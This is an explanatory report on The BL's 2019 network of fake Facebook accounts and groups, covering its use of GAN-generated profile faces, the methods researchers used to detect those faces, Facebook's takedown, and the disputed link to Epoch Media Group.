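# OperationFFS: AI-generated faces in The BL's fake Facebook network, 2019

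## The BL and its fake accounts, up to mid-December 2019

On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed more than 900 accounts, Pages and groups from a network that promoted The BL ("The Beauty of Life"), an American outlet devoted to President Donald Trump. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, Gleicher (2019) announced for the company that some of the accounts posed as Americans using portraits generated by a neural network. The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had studied part of the network with the analysis company Graphika, and their researchers knew of no earlier large-scale use of such faces (DFRLab, 2019).

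The network began using AI-generated faces late, after months of relying on older kinds of fake accounts. Outside investigators had been describing the network publicly since October.

### The Epoch Times, The BL and the advertising ban

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that Li Hongzhi introduced in China in 1992. Its followers practice five meditation exercises and try to improve their moral character. The Chinese government cracked down on the movement in 1999 and has persecuted its members ever since. In 2000, followers abroad founded The Epoch Times to counter Chinese state propaganda and report on the persecution. It began as a Chinese-language newspaper run from a graduate student's basement in Georgia. Li has called the paper and its sister outlets "our media", but The Epoch Times denies any official affiliation with Falun Gong. Roose (2020) found the separation between the two unclear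 in *How The Epoch Times Created a Giant Influence Machine*, a New York Times investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from more than a dozen former employees.

In 2016 and 2017, The Epoch Times began to back Trump as an ally against the Chinese Communist Party and to rely on Facebook for growth. The paper and its affiliates opened dozens of Pages, drew an audience with feel-good videos and clickbait, and then promoted subscriptions and partisan news to it. The Facebook plan came from Trung Vu, the former head of Epoch Times Vietnam who later ran The BL, according to emails that Roose reviewed. An unnamed former employee of the Vietnamese outlet told Roose that staff there ran its Pages through fake accounts. This broke Facebook's rules, but Vu reportedly defended it as protection against Chinese surveillance. The claim about fake accounts comes from that one person, though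 the network around The BL worked in much the same way.

The BL appeared around 2016. On Facebook it likened itself to "a pure mountain spring" and promised to show the most beautiful aspects of life. The fact-checking site Snopes first reported on the outlet on 11 October 2019 and found that it resembled a campaign outlet. The BL reposted White House statements unedited, tied the whistleblower in the Ukraine affair to a plot by the financier George Soros, and spread the claim that the Clinton family has its enemies killed. At least one of its Pages promoted QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. The BL told Snopes that it had no connection with The Epoch Times, but Snopes did not believe this.

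By then Facebook had barred The Epoch Times from advertising. *Facebook bans Epoch Times ads after huge pro-Trump buy* (Zadrozny and Collins, 2019), published by NBC News, reported that the newspaper had spent about $2 million in a year on ads that favored Trump, more than anyone except Trump's own campaign. Until mid-July 2019 the ads ran under the newspaper's own name. Then they moved to Pages with names like "Honest Paper" and "Pure American Journalism", with unfamiliar companies listed as the sponsors, and more than $450,000 was spent through these Pages in thirty days. Facebook, which requires ads to name their sponsor accurately, imposed the ban in August. The newspaper's publisher, Stephen Gregory, responded that these were ordinary subscription ads and that Facebook had approved every one, but he did not address the unbranded Pages.

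The BL stopped advertising in the same month, after spending at least $510,698. According to Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019), published on 12 November, Facebook had taken down at least 1,929 of The BL's ads for breaking advertising rules. Groups could reach the same people without being subject to those rules, which Snopes saw as part of their appeal. But the ban cannot fully explain the use of groups. Most of the fake accounts on Snopes' list seem to date from between June and October 2019, so work on the network had probably begun while the ads were still running.

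### How a group was built

On Facebook a Page is a public outlet that users follow, and a group is a forum that they join. The company's definitions, quoted in the UGA Alumni Association's *How to Utilize Facebook for Your Chapter* (2016), reserve Pages for the official representatives of organizations, businesses, celebrities and brands, but let anyone create a group. A group's administrators control its settings and can screen new members and posts. Moderators help them but cannot change the settings. According to Facebook's *Pages and Groups*, a guide for game developers, whoever runs a Page can use it to create a group, or link it to an existing one, and then manage that group under the Page's name instead of their own.

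Whoever started a group for The BL used a fake account or one of these Pages. In *The Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior of TheBL network on Facebook*, published on the website SecJuice on 1 November 2019, independent researcher Sarah Thompson reported that almost every group had a matching Page with the same name and cover picture, which was usually one of the group's administrators. Most of these matching Pages had no posts and few likes. They served the same purpose as fake accounts, Thompson pointed out, but didn't have to pass as people, and a portrait of the president or an American flag lent their posts some authority.

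Accounts belonging to The BL's real staff joined groups soon after they were created and often became administrators. Snopes followed several groups from their first day and repeatedly found the same people, especially one of the outlet's on-camera hosts, whose profile was among the first to join a series of pro-Trump groups created on 13 October 2019. Large numbers of fake accounts then joined. For a while, the operators also linked the groups to official BL Pages, which brought in real members from among the Pages' followers. One of these Pages, The BL's Best Videos, was an administrator of at least 25 groups. Many groups dwindled, but those that grew usually lost any visible link to The BL and continued to distribute its articles.

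Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies online misinformation, told Snopes that the fake members were there to make the shared content look real, as if many ordinary people supported it. He said accounts with a single purpose could be slipshod and still work, and contrasted them with the highly realistic fake Americans that Russian operators had created.

Inside the groups, members found pro-Trump memes, links to TheBL.com and invitations to sign up for text messages. A pinned post might show Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, with a request to type "beautiful" underneath, since comments raise a group's engagement figures. All the groups Thompson examined had the same rule, that members should share links from websites or personal accounts and not from other Pages and groups. On 6 November a fake account named "Josephson Magnolia" announced in one group that only The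 BL's Pages were exempt, and blamed Facebook's tightening control of fake news. But Thompson found that another tier of the network's accounts shared posts from its groups in groups run by other people.

Thompson thought the large number of groups was deliberate. Their names used nearly every combination of election-year words, so someone who searched Facebook for a Trump group was likely to end up in one of The BL's. She argued that this drowned out forums where real conservatives talked to each other. The names support her claim about searches, but neither she nor Snopes had measurements of the effect on real forums. Nobody outside Facebook could tell how many real people were in The BL's groups or how many had missed a genuine group because of them.

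### Why deleting the accounts was not enough

Facebook already had a rule for this sort of operation, which Gleicher (2019), its head of cybersecurity policy, restated in October in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. Coordinated inauthentic behavior means accounts and Pages working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Facebook acts on the deception regardless of the content, most of which would be acceptable political speech if real people were sharing it. Gleicher wrote that if a domestic campaign relied centrally on fake accounts, the company would remove everything directly involved, including authentic accounts, Pages and groups. It would apply its broadest measures to campaigns by governments or foreign actors. For spam and bought engagement that did not depend mainly on fake accounts, it might only issue a warning or lower the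 ranking.

Outsiders saw a much narrower change in November. Fake accounts disappeared in large numbers, but the groups stayed because of their mixed teams of administrators. In one group, "We Stand with President Trump KAG 2020!" (the initials stand for "Keep America Great"), the fake administrators, including "Josephson Magnolia", vanished from Facebook on 22 November. The only administrator left was the on-camera host. The next day the group had seven new administrators. Nobody but the host had the power to appoint them during those hours, according to Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive 'BL' Network, It's Not Working* (2019), published on 13 December, so the appointments must have been made through the host's account, though a colleague could have been using it.

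A branded Page could also serve as a group's host. As long as one staff account or official Page survived in each group, The BL kept its members and its name in the search results, and a deletion removed only some accounts that it could replace within a day. To stop this, Facebook would have had to remove the groups themselves, or the real people and verified Pages that held them, which was the remedy in its own October policy. By 13 December, Snopes could find no sign that Facebook had acted against any staff member's profile, and The BL's branded Pages still carried Facebook's verification mark.

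### Counting the network

The investigators were counting a moving target, and each drew the boundary differently.

| Date in 2019 | Investigator | Fake accounts | Groups | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Snopes | no total | 82 groups and Pages together | |
| 1 November | Thompson | about 250 | 77 | about 100 |
| 12 November | Snopes | 315 | 103 | 73 |
| 13 December | Snopes | more than 400, all new | at least 131 | at least 67 |

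For its October count, Snopes started with 22 Pages that carried The BL's logo. It then added at least 60 groups and Pages that lacked the logo but had The BL's staff among their administrators, or displayed the outlet's website or its address in Middletown, New York. Some of these had previously posted different content. One Chinese-language Page with more than 800,000 followers had posted mostly sultry pictures of women until 2017, when it changed its name and began posting uplifting thoughts about relationships. Snopes later reported a higher tally for the same investigation, 69 Pages and 91 groups. The October report also gave a combined total of 28 million followers, which probably counts people who followed several Pages more than once. Only about 3.5 million of these followers belonged to the groups and Pages without the logo. The largest Page, with over 10 million followers, was in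 Spanish.

Thompson compiled by hand a spreadsheet of about 275 profiles that spread the network's posts or ran its groups. She judged that about 25 of them belonged to real people, who were American and Vietnamese staff. She listed accounts by web address because their names and pictures kept changing. Several times she thought she had found a new profile, then saw that it was already in the spreadsheet with a different name and face. She counted fewer groups than Snopes and more Pages, as one would expect from two searches that began in different places.

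In November, Snopes found the 315 fake accounts by following links from official BL Pages to groups, tracing administrators from one group to the next, and checking other groups that Facebook recommended. A month later, 282 of the accounts were gone, but only one of the 103 groups was. Meanwhile, the network had added more than 400 new fake accounts, or "some 450" according to the newsletter that Snopes (2019) sent out the next day. Facebook did not tell Snopes whether its staff or its automated systems had made the deletions. A week later, Gleicher wrote that the automated systems had removed many of the network's fake accounts, which suggests that most of the 282 were removed by routine screening and that nobody had yet decided to act on the network as a whole.

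These figures cannot be added into one total, because Thompson's list and Snopes' November list cover much the same weeks and share at least one name, the busy "Josephson Magnolia", and nobody has published the full overlap. Only Snopes' own two counts can safely be added, because Snopes described the 400 as accounts created since its November report. Together, they come to more than 700 fake accounts serving The BL, documented in two months.

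### From borrowed faces to generated ones

Many of the fake American profiles had previously used other names. A Facebook profile's web address can keep an earlier name after the owner changes the displayed one, and both Thompson and Snopes found Vietnamese names in the addresses of profiles now presented as American. Snopes suspected that The BL had bought or otherwise acquired disused accounts. Whoever converted them was careless with the details. A suspicious number of profiles listed their home as Texas City, Texas, or California City, California, and one listed the Los Angeles Lakers, a basketball team, as its school. When Snopes wrote to a supposed resident of Arizona, the person who answered claimed to be in India, then in Kenya, and admitted to having five profiles.

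The pictures were no better at first. In a retrospective, Snopes (2020) described how the operators moved from stolen pictures to obvious stock photos and then to generated faces, adapting each time they were exposed. The first two stages overlapped, however. In November 2019, three administrators of a single group had the faces of the actors Glenn Close, Helen Mirren and Julie Walters, while many other profiles in the network used portraits from Unsplash, a free photo site. The network had used stock photos since at least July, when "Phillip Parshall", a profile that Thompson followed, swapped one Unsplash face for another.

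Reverse image search can trace both kinds of picture because a copy exists elsewhere. The user submits a picture, and a service such as TinEye reduces it to a compact digital signature, or "fingerprint", and compares this with the fingerprints of images it has gathered from the web. It can find a copy even after someone has cropped, edited or resized it. An actor's publicity portrait therefore leads back to pages about the actor, and an Unsplash portrait to the photographer's page. Thompson identified the photographers whose portraits were used by several fake accounts. Such checks also reveal accounts that share a picture, such as "James Roscoe" and "James Anderson", which used the same stock photo.

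The accounts that replaced earlier ones after Snopes' November report used generated faces as their profile pictures, a change Snopes reported on 13 December. How many did so is less certain. Snopes described the 400 new profiles collectively, whereas DFRLab, whose researchers had access to only part of the network, wrote of dozens and said other accounts still used pictures from elsewhere online.

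Such faces were easy to get by then. They were made with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. In 2019 the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com began showing anyone who visited a new GAN-generated face each time they refreshed the page. Deceptive campaigns used the site widely, according to DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025). Snopes did not identify the tool used to make The BL's pictures.

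A reverse image search cannot find an original source for a generated portrait, because the software created the image and there is no earlier copy on a photographer's page or celebrity site. TinEye does not normally look for different pictures of a similar subject, so it would find a match only if the operators had used the same portrait again somewhere it had indexed. An empty result is weak evidence that a face is artificial, because a private person's holiday snapshot will often produce one too. Investigators could still identify the new accounts by the groups they administered, as they had the old ones, but to show that a face was artificial they had to find evidence in the picture itself.

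## The takedown and the joint report, 20 December 2019

In November Facebook had deleted fake accounts but not the groups. On 20 December it removed the groups and the Pages that helped run them, and banned The BL. Gleicher listed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, a total of 927.

The 610 accounts removed included authentic accounts as well as fake ones, and real people in the US had helped to manage the Pages and groups. The figure seems to leave out the many fake accounts that Facebook's automated systems had deleted before that day, so it could be correct even though Snopes had documented 700 or more.

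### Audience and spending

About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages. WIRED's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) described this as pushing pro-Trump narratives to about 55 million users, but the follower count doesn't establish that reach, because following a Page does not mean seeing its posts. Gleicher said the vast majority of the followers were outside the US. CNN's *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces* raised the possibility that some followers were fake accounts, and Facebook did not say how many were real.

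The groups, where the fake Americans were most active, were much smaller than the Pages. About 381,500 accounts, presumably including the fake ones, had joined at least one group. That was less than one percent of the Pages' following. About 92,000 more accounts followed the network on Instagram.

Facebook said the removed accounts, including authentic ones, had spent at most $9.5 million on advertising, paid in US dollars and at least six other currencies, among them Korean won and Vietnamese dong. The figure does not show how much went to pro-Trump ads or to ads bought by fake accounts. Collins reported this maximum as the actual total in *Pro-Trump media outlet used artificial intelligence to create fake people, Facebook says*, for NBC News, and attributed the spending to Epoch Media Group, which denies any affiliation with The BL.

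Facebook shared its findings with Twitter and with Google, which owns YouTube. Twitter told CNN that it had suspended about 700 accounts originating from Vietnam that day, for being fake and for spam. Its early findings showed no link to a state.

### What Graphika and DFRLab found

Before announcing the removal, Facebook gave the two organizations information on part of the network. Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) used it in *#OperationFFS* to examine accounts that the public could no longer see by the time the joint report came out. Because they had only the material Facebook supplied, patterns in it may not hold for the rest of the network.

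Most of the fake accounts that the researchers examined served a cluster of more than 80 groups and Pages promoting Trump. They ran the groups, and in some, according to DFRLab, every administrator was a fake account. They also added to the membership, liked posts and shared The BL's articles, along with a few from The Epoch Times. The researchers called this an "artificial amplification factory" and could see no other function for it.

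The operators had created some of their many accounts in batches only minutes apart, which is hard to explain if each belonged to a different person. Some accounts also posted through Postcron, an automation tool that kept up their rate of posting with nobody at the keyboard. Thompson had already suspected something like this, reasoning that no person could responsibly maintain 77 groups.

The joint report also confirmed that people in Vietnam partly or mainly managed many of the groups about American politics. The evidence from outside Facebook was weaker. Accounts that Twitter later suspended had retweeted The BL's two Twitter accounts in large numbers, and the viewing pattern of a YouTube channel with The BL's branding suggested that someone had inflated its audience.

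### How a GAN makes a face

To show that some of the profile pictures were artificial, the researchers relied on errors typical of GANs, and these errors follow from how such a system learns. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator G, takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image, G(z). The other, the discriminator D, takes an image x and gives a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real one from the training collection. A single quantity V measures how well the discriminator is doing:

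V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training adjusts D to maximize V and G to minimize it, which mathematicians write as min over G, max over D. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Suppose that early in training D gives every real photograph 0.9 and every generated one 0.2. Using natural logarithms, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. As the generator improves, D becomes less able to separate the two kinds, and if it eventually gives everything 0.5, V falls to 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest possible value of V against the best possible discriminator, and that V reaches it only when generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The proof assumes networks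 of unlimited capacity, so it does not guarantee that real systems will reach this point.

In December 2018 three researchers at the chip company NVIDIA published the StyleGAN design in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). They kept the existing training contest but rebuilt the generator. In their system, a small network of eight layers converts 512 random numbers into settings called styles. The picture starts as a fixed block of learned values on a 4 by 4 grid. The generator then repeatedly doubles the resolution until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and at each stage the styles rescale the current values.

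Styles applied at the coarsest stages determine pose, the general shape of the face and whether the person wears glasses. Styles at the middle stages affect smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those at the last stages mostly set the colors. The generator also adds random noise at every layer, which determines details such as where individual hairs fall. The public website ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com used StyleGAN, according to DFRLab. Graphika and DFRLab could not determine whether the operators took their pictures from a public site or ran the software themselves.

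### Flaws in the pictures

The generator has to learn from the photographs that earrings come in pairs, and training doesn't penalize it for mistakes that the discriminator misses. Nimmo and colleagues therefore looked at features that should be symmetrical, especially glasses and earrings, and at the background, which often contained shapes that didn't match any real object. They found all three kinds of flaw in the network's profile pictures. Free Malaysia Today's *Facebook removes hundreds of fake pro-Trump accounts* (2019), a wire story, also mentions misshapen ears.

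One of the portraits belonged to "Alfonzo Macias", an administrator of a group in the network. The two sides of the glasses did not match, and the background was poorly defined. The researchers sent the portrait to experts at the University of Naples Federico II, who concluded with 99.9 percent certainty that a GAN had made it. This is strong evidence about that one portrait, but it does not show how often inspection by eye is wrong, and it cannot be applied to the other portraits.

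Later work gives a better idea of how much such inspection misses. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, collected 1,420 Twitter accounts that used GAN portraits. Two of the researchers independently examined the pictures of 604 accounts and agreed on clear defects in 60.1 percent. They did not both find a clear defect in the remaining 40 percent or so, even though they were looking for one. Facebook users scrolling past small round pictures would probably notice even less.

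StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, made fake faces even harder to detect by eye. *CNN Detection of GAN-Generated Face Images based on Cross-Band Co-occurrences Analysis* (2020; CNN stands for convolutional neural network) describes StyleGAN2 faces as leaving no visual clues in the face or background. That was too sweeping, since Yang and colleagues still found many defects years later in pictures from real-world use, but individual portraits could certainly pass as real.

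### Why the eyes line up

A different test works on pictures without any visible flaw. When 40 StyleGAN portraits are overlaid, each partly transparent, the hair, clothes and backgrounds blur together but the eyes line up. With 40 ordinary snapshots, the eyes would blur too.

This comes from the training photographs. Karras and colleagues gathered 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr and used software to align and crop them before training. In the resulting images, the eyes sit at nearly the same two points regardless of the person or the angle of the head. The discriminator could easily reject an image with its eyes elsewhere, so the generator learns to place them at those points.

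Yang and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They use face-recognition software to find the center of each eye and express its position as a fraction of the picture's width and height. They then add the two eyes' distances from their expected points and divide the sum by 2√2, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A picture scores 1 if the software finds no face or more than one. Scores under 0.02 count as suspicious.

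The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the expected points are (0.38, 0.48) for the left eye and (0.62, 0.48) for the right.

| Invented picture | Left eye | Right eye | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated portrait | (0.39, 0.48) | (0.62, 0.49) | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Snapshot, head tilted | (0.30, 0.42) | (0.50, 0.32) | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The same generated portrait, cropped | (0.19, 0.31) | (0.49, 0.32) | 0.26 and 0.20 | 0.16 |

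Each eye of the uncropped portrait is only four pixels from its expected position in a picture 400 pixels wide. If the operator cuts a quarter off the left side and a quarter off the top, as in the last row, the artificial face scores worse than the snapshot. Heavy stretching or tilting can also defeat the test, and the test may not work on newer kinds of image generator.

The measurement can also flag real photos, because a real person's eyes are sometimes where a generated face's eyes would be. Yang and colleagues ran it on the profile pictures of 254,275 active Twitter users. It flagged 1,181 of them, but two of the researchers inspected these and agreed that only 113 were likely or highly likely to be generated. At least on a random sample, then, about nine in ten flagged pictures failed their deliberately strict inspection.

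The test is stronger evidence when applied to a set of accounts already linked by other evidence. Fewer than one in 200 of those random users had a picture that scored below 0.02. If five unrelated people chose their pictures independently, the chance of all five scoring that low would be about two in a trillion. But the pictures may not be independent, since a photographer who crops every headshot alike could produce the same alignment. Mismatched earrings or a distorted background would help rule this out, which is a good reason to use the tests together.

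### Was it the first large-scale use?

DFRLab wrote that dozens of the fake accounts had generated profile pictures, in the first large-scale deployment it knew of. WIRED reported that the researchers had found 18 images likely to have come from a GAN. DFRLab may have been counting accounts and WIRED images, since several accounts could have shared a face, as some of The BL's earlier profiles had shared stock photos. But the wire story refers to dozens of faces. The researchers may instead have identified 18 with some confidence and estimated that there were dozens in total. The published reports do not settle this. Eighteen images is the safer minimum, and neither figure justifies describing all 610 removed accounts as having artificial faces.

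Isolated cases of apparently AI-generated profile photos had appeared earlier. In March 2019 a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones" became active and listed a job at a Washington think tank, which told the Associated Press that it employed nobody of that name. Satter (2019) reported in *Experts*, the news agency's investigation, that the portrait appeared to be GAN-generated. Hao Li, a computer graphics researcher at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek.

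Fifty-two people had accepted her invitations, including a senior State Department official and an economist under consideration for the Federal Reserve. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, doubted the profile because he thought he ought to have heard of her. In *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa (2019) suggested that this might be the first publicly documented use of such a face in a malign influence campaign. They could not establish who had made the profile or what it was for.

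WIRED wrote more broadly that the researchers had never before seen the technology support an inauthentic social media campaign, but if "Katie Jones" belonged to a campaign, The BL's network was not the first. It does seem to have been the first documented case in which operators gave such faces to a whole set of accounts. The qualification "known to the authors" is important because an earlier network could easily have gone unrecorded. Platforms were deleting millions of fake accounts without publishing their pictures, and nobody had yet searched a large sample of profiles for generated faces.

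In *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Mark New Step for Disinformation*, Alba (2019) reported for The New York Times that computer scientists had long feared this use of AI and were worried to see it in a coordinated effort. Nimmo and colleagues were concerned by how easily the operators had obtained so many AI-generated faces, and called for research into automated ways of finding such faces.

### Did the faces help?

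Gleicher told Collins that Facebook had found the accounts through their behavior, and that generated portraits were more likely to set off its automatic detection than to hide anyone. Some of the profiles support his view, because they would have looked fake even with a realistic portrait. "Ellen Dancey", a moderator of a popular BL Page, had a man's face, and the profile's only post read "Hello, wellcom to my face book." The generated faces also did not conceal the links between accounts and groups.

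But the faces had uses besides hiding accounts from Facebook. A newly generated face also defeated reverse image search and made the account look plausibly American to other members of a group. A cheap, endless supply of unused faces was useful for accounts that filled member lists or administrator slots, even if each account lasted only a few weeks.

Testing Gleicher's stronger claim, that the faces made detection more likely, would require comparing fake accounts that behaved alike and differed only in their pictures. Facebook had the records to do this but published no such comparison. Other operators were evidently not deterred from using such faces. Bond (2022), in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*, reported for NPR that more than two-thirds of the operations that Facebook's parent company removed that year used them. This shows that the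 faces were popular, but it can't show that they worked, because it counts only operations that were caught.

### Five months of watching

Snopes (2020) complained in January that Facebook, by its own account, had known of the network since July 2019, then commissioned a study and observed for five months. Snopes had sent Facebook lists of fake profiles in November and December. On the day of the takedown, Snopes (2019) reported that Facebook employees had opened nearly all its messages hundreds of times but answered only one. Vinny Green, Snopes's vice president of operations, told Collins that there had been no response, which was a slight overstatement. He also accused Facebook of contempt for the independent press. Relations were already poor because Snopes had left Facebook's paid fact-checking program in February 2019.

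In its announcement, Facebook credited "open source reporting" without naming anyone. Asked about this, Gleicher told Collins that every piece of such reporting was valuable, and added, "We've got to take the time to find the whole network." Elsewhere he called Snopes' work "essential".

The reply is somewhat persuasive. When Facebook deleted only the fake accounts in November, the network replaced a group's administrators within a day. To remove everything at once, Facebook had to find it all first, and it could have known in July that the network existed without having mapped it. Facebook's final count of 156 groups and 89 Pages was also higher than the 131 groups and 67 Pages that Snopes had found a week earlier.

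Still, a small newsroom working from public pages had come fairly close to those totals in about two months. While Facebook investigated, its automated systems kept deleting accounts, which warned the operators and gave them a reason to make new ones. The operators switched to generated faces during this period. Finding the whole network could justify some delay, but Gleicher did not explain why the takedown took until December, or why Facebook could not at least have stopped The BL's verified Pages and known staff accounts from running groups in the meantime.

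## Who was responsible: the dispute and its aftermath, 2019 to 2026

On 20 December 2019, Facebook banned only The BL, but Gleicher wrote that Facebook's investigation had "linked this activity to Epoch Media Group", a larger company, and to people in Vietnam "working on its behalf". Epoch Media Group denied this within hours.

The dispute that followed often conflated three claims: that The BL ran the fake accounts, that The BL grew out of Epoch Times Vietnam, and that Epoch Media Group directed the operation or at least knew of it. There is good evidence for the first two. The case against Epoch Media Group is weaker, and its most important part is a claim Facebook made without publishing the supporting records.

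### The BL's own role

Snopes inferred The BL's responsibility mainly from the order in which people joined the groups, with real staff arriving before the fake members. Besides the on-camera host, Snopes repeatedly saw an account with the name of The BL's managing editor in newly opened groups. An outsider could hardly have got The BL's staff to run the groups, or used the host's account to appoint new administrators in November, though one could have created the fake members, perhaps to embarrass The BL.

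Facebook, which had internal records that Snopes lacked, reached the same conclusion. It added that the operators had mixed real and fake administrators to evade enforcement.

Hired outsiders may have done some of the work. One person who answered Snopes was supposedly from Arizona but replied from India or Kenya, and doesn't sound like a member of the editorial staff. Using outsiders would not clear The BL of responsibility, since it benefited from the work and its employees helped run the groups. Trung Vu, The BL's president, did not reply when Snopes asked in December about the company's behavior on social media.

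### From Epoch Times Vietnam to The BL

The company behind The BL first registered in California in 2016, as Beauties of Life, Inc. It later moved its registration to Wyoming, where corporate documents name two directors, Vu and John Nania. Nania was editor in chief of the English-language Epoch Times from 2004 to 2015. The BL told Snopes that Vu headed Epoch Times Vietnam from 2014, worked at NTD, a television broadcaster with ties to Falun Gong, from mid-2016 to the end of 2017, and then worked full-time on The BL.

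The BL also told Snopes that it owned its servers. Snopes found at least one that Vu had registered to Epoch Times Vietnam, well after The BL had its own company. After Snopes reported this, the registered name changed to "The Beauty of Life [formerly known as] Epoch Times Vietnam". Visitors to the Vietnamese outlet's website who chose the English edition landed on TheBL.com, and Snopes concluded that The BL was that English edition. The altered registration is the most telling detail, because whoever edited it could have deleted "Epoch Times Vietnam" but kept it as The BL's former name.

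In a statement that Emmons quoted in *The Epoch Times denies responsibility for fake Facebook accounts*, Epoch Media Group acknowledged that The BL "is connected with" the Vietnamese company, but said that the group "was forced to cut ties" with that company in October 2018. Stephen Gregory, the publisher of The Epoch Times, had already told Snopes that the Vietnamese edition had not been part of the group since about then.

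Gregory says the group "has never been affiliated with BL", but he also says the Vietnamese edition belonged to the group until October 2018. The BL had existed since 2016, and if it was already the Vietnamese edition's English version in those two years, it was once part of the group. His denial could still be true if The BL was a separate business that joined with the Vietnamese company only after the break. The incorporation papers fit that explanation better than the server registration does.

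But the date also helps Epoch Media Group. Most of the fake accounts on Snopes' November list seem to have been created in June 2019 or later, at least eight months after the break, so a shared past cannot show who was directing them by then.

### Did Epoch Media Group direct it, or know?

Snopes and Facebook cited several other signs of a connection, and The BL or Epoch Media Group responded to most of them.

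| Evidence | Supplied by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vu used an NTD email address in The BL's corporate registration in January 2019 | Snopes | The BL: it was an old address |
| Several of The BL's staff came from The Epoch Times; two wrote for it until June and August 2019 | Snopes | Gregory: former employees are no evidence of a connection |
| The managing editor's LinkedIn profile gave The Epoch Times as current employer in October 2019 | Snopes | The BL: staff who once worked there now work full time for The BL |
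| Property records tie The BL's office in Middletown, New York, to Sound of Hope, a Falun Gong radio network | Snopes | The BL: it rents the office (it did not say from whom) |
| A video on The Epoch Times' website credited The Epoch Times, NTD and The BL as sponsors | Snopes | Gregory: an outside producer listed the companies that promoted it |
| Executives of The BL were active administrators of Epoch Media Group Pages on 20 December 2019 | Facebook | Emmons: former employees stayed on the lists long after leaving |

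Most of these items show that the people involved knew each other and moved between the same employers. One would expect such ties among outlets run by followers of one spiritual movement, whether or not anyone in New York was giving orders. Roose described The Epoch Times as a decentralized cluster of regional chapters, each a separate nonprofit, so shared staff and premises are weak evidence of who was in charge. LinkedIn profiles are also weak evidence, because people neglect to update them. The BL's on-camera host still listed a job at the Orange County edition of The Epoch Times, but Gregory told Snopes that the host had left in October 2016 and that the edition had closed years before.

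The administrator roles matter more, because an administrator can control a Page. When Gregory denied any link, a Facebook spokesperson replied that he might not know that "executives at The BL were active admins on Epoch Media Group Pages". The spokesperson said they had held those roles until Facebook deactivated their accounts that morning. Emmons, writing for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, attributed this to outdated lists, saying that some of these people had been administrators while they worked for Epoch Media Group and that it took a long time to remove their names. Emmons did not quote anyone from the group for this explanation.

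The disagreement depends on what "active" meant. If the executives were still posting to those Pages or changing their settings in December 2019, the two organizations were working together, or at least one was letting the other use its property. If the executives were only listed on the Pages, it was carelessness. Facebook's records would presumably have settled this, but it published no activity logs and did not say which executives or Pages it meant. The spokesperson's wording also left open the possibility that Gregory did not know, so it was far from an accusation that he had approved the fake accounts.

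The announcement gave the size of the network, some sample posts and the sentence of attribution, but no messages, payments or account records connecting Epoch Media Group with the fake profiles. Outside researchers didn't supply that evidence either. Nimmo and colleagues called The BL "reportedly an offshoot" of the group, and DFRLab cited Facebook and open-source researchers for the link.

Gregory responded that a former employee had founded The BL and that it employed others, but that this proved nothing about the two organizations, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Purges Hundreds of Accounts Tied to Conservative Outlet*. He wanted Facebook to retract the claim and lift its ban on the group's advertising. The group also called Facebook's language "irresponsibly unclear", because the word "linked" suggested responsibility without showing any. In a letter published on the Village News website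 in January 2020, The Epoch Times (2020) objected that Facebook had not contacted the group before publishing, and asked Facebook to state that the group had neither coordinated with The BL nor been responsible for its actions. The letter cited Snopes's report of The BL's denial but omitted that Snopes did not believe it.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair, but the one about vagueness was less fair, since "working on its behalf" is a definite and serious claim.

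Facebook's penalties did not match that claim. Gregory told Emmons that the takedown had not affected Epoch Media Group's own Pages. Yet Gleicher had presented the network as a case of foreign and government interference. In such cases, according to Facebook's *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the company removes everything on its platform connected to the operation and to "the people and organizations behind it". Either Facebook did not count the group among those organizations, or it chose not to apply its own rule. In December it said only that it was still investigating "all linked networks".

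### Money or politics

A week before the takedown, Snopes asked two academics why anyone would run such an operation. Joshua Tucker, a professor of politics and data science at New York University, saw no obvious reason for a Vietnamese media company to promote Trump. He thought it more likely that the company was making money from the operation, or that somebody was paying for it, than that it cared about American politics, but said he had no evidence to decide between the first two explanations. Linvill, the Clemson professor, thought The BL was largely motivated by money.

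Profit is a plausible motive, since an audience as large as The BL's is commercially valuable. But Tucker treats The BL as an ordinary Vietnamese company. Its founder came from outlets whose backers saw Trump as an ally against the Chinese Communist Party, which gave The BL a political motive that an ordinary company would not have had. The two motives are also compatible, as they were at The Epoch Times. Neither establishes who was in charge, because The BL could have shared the movement's aims without taking instructions from anyone in New York.

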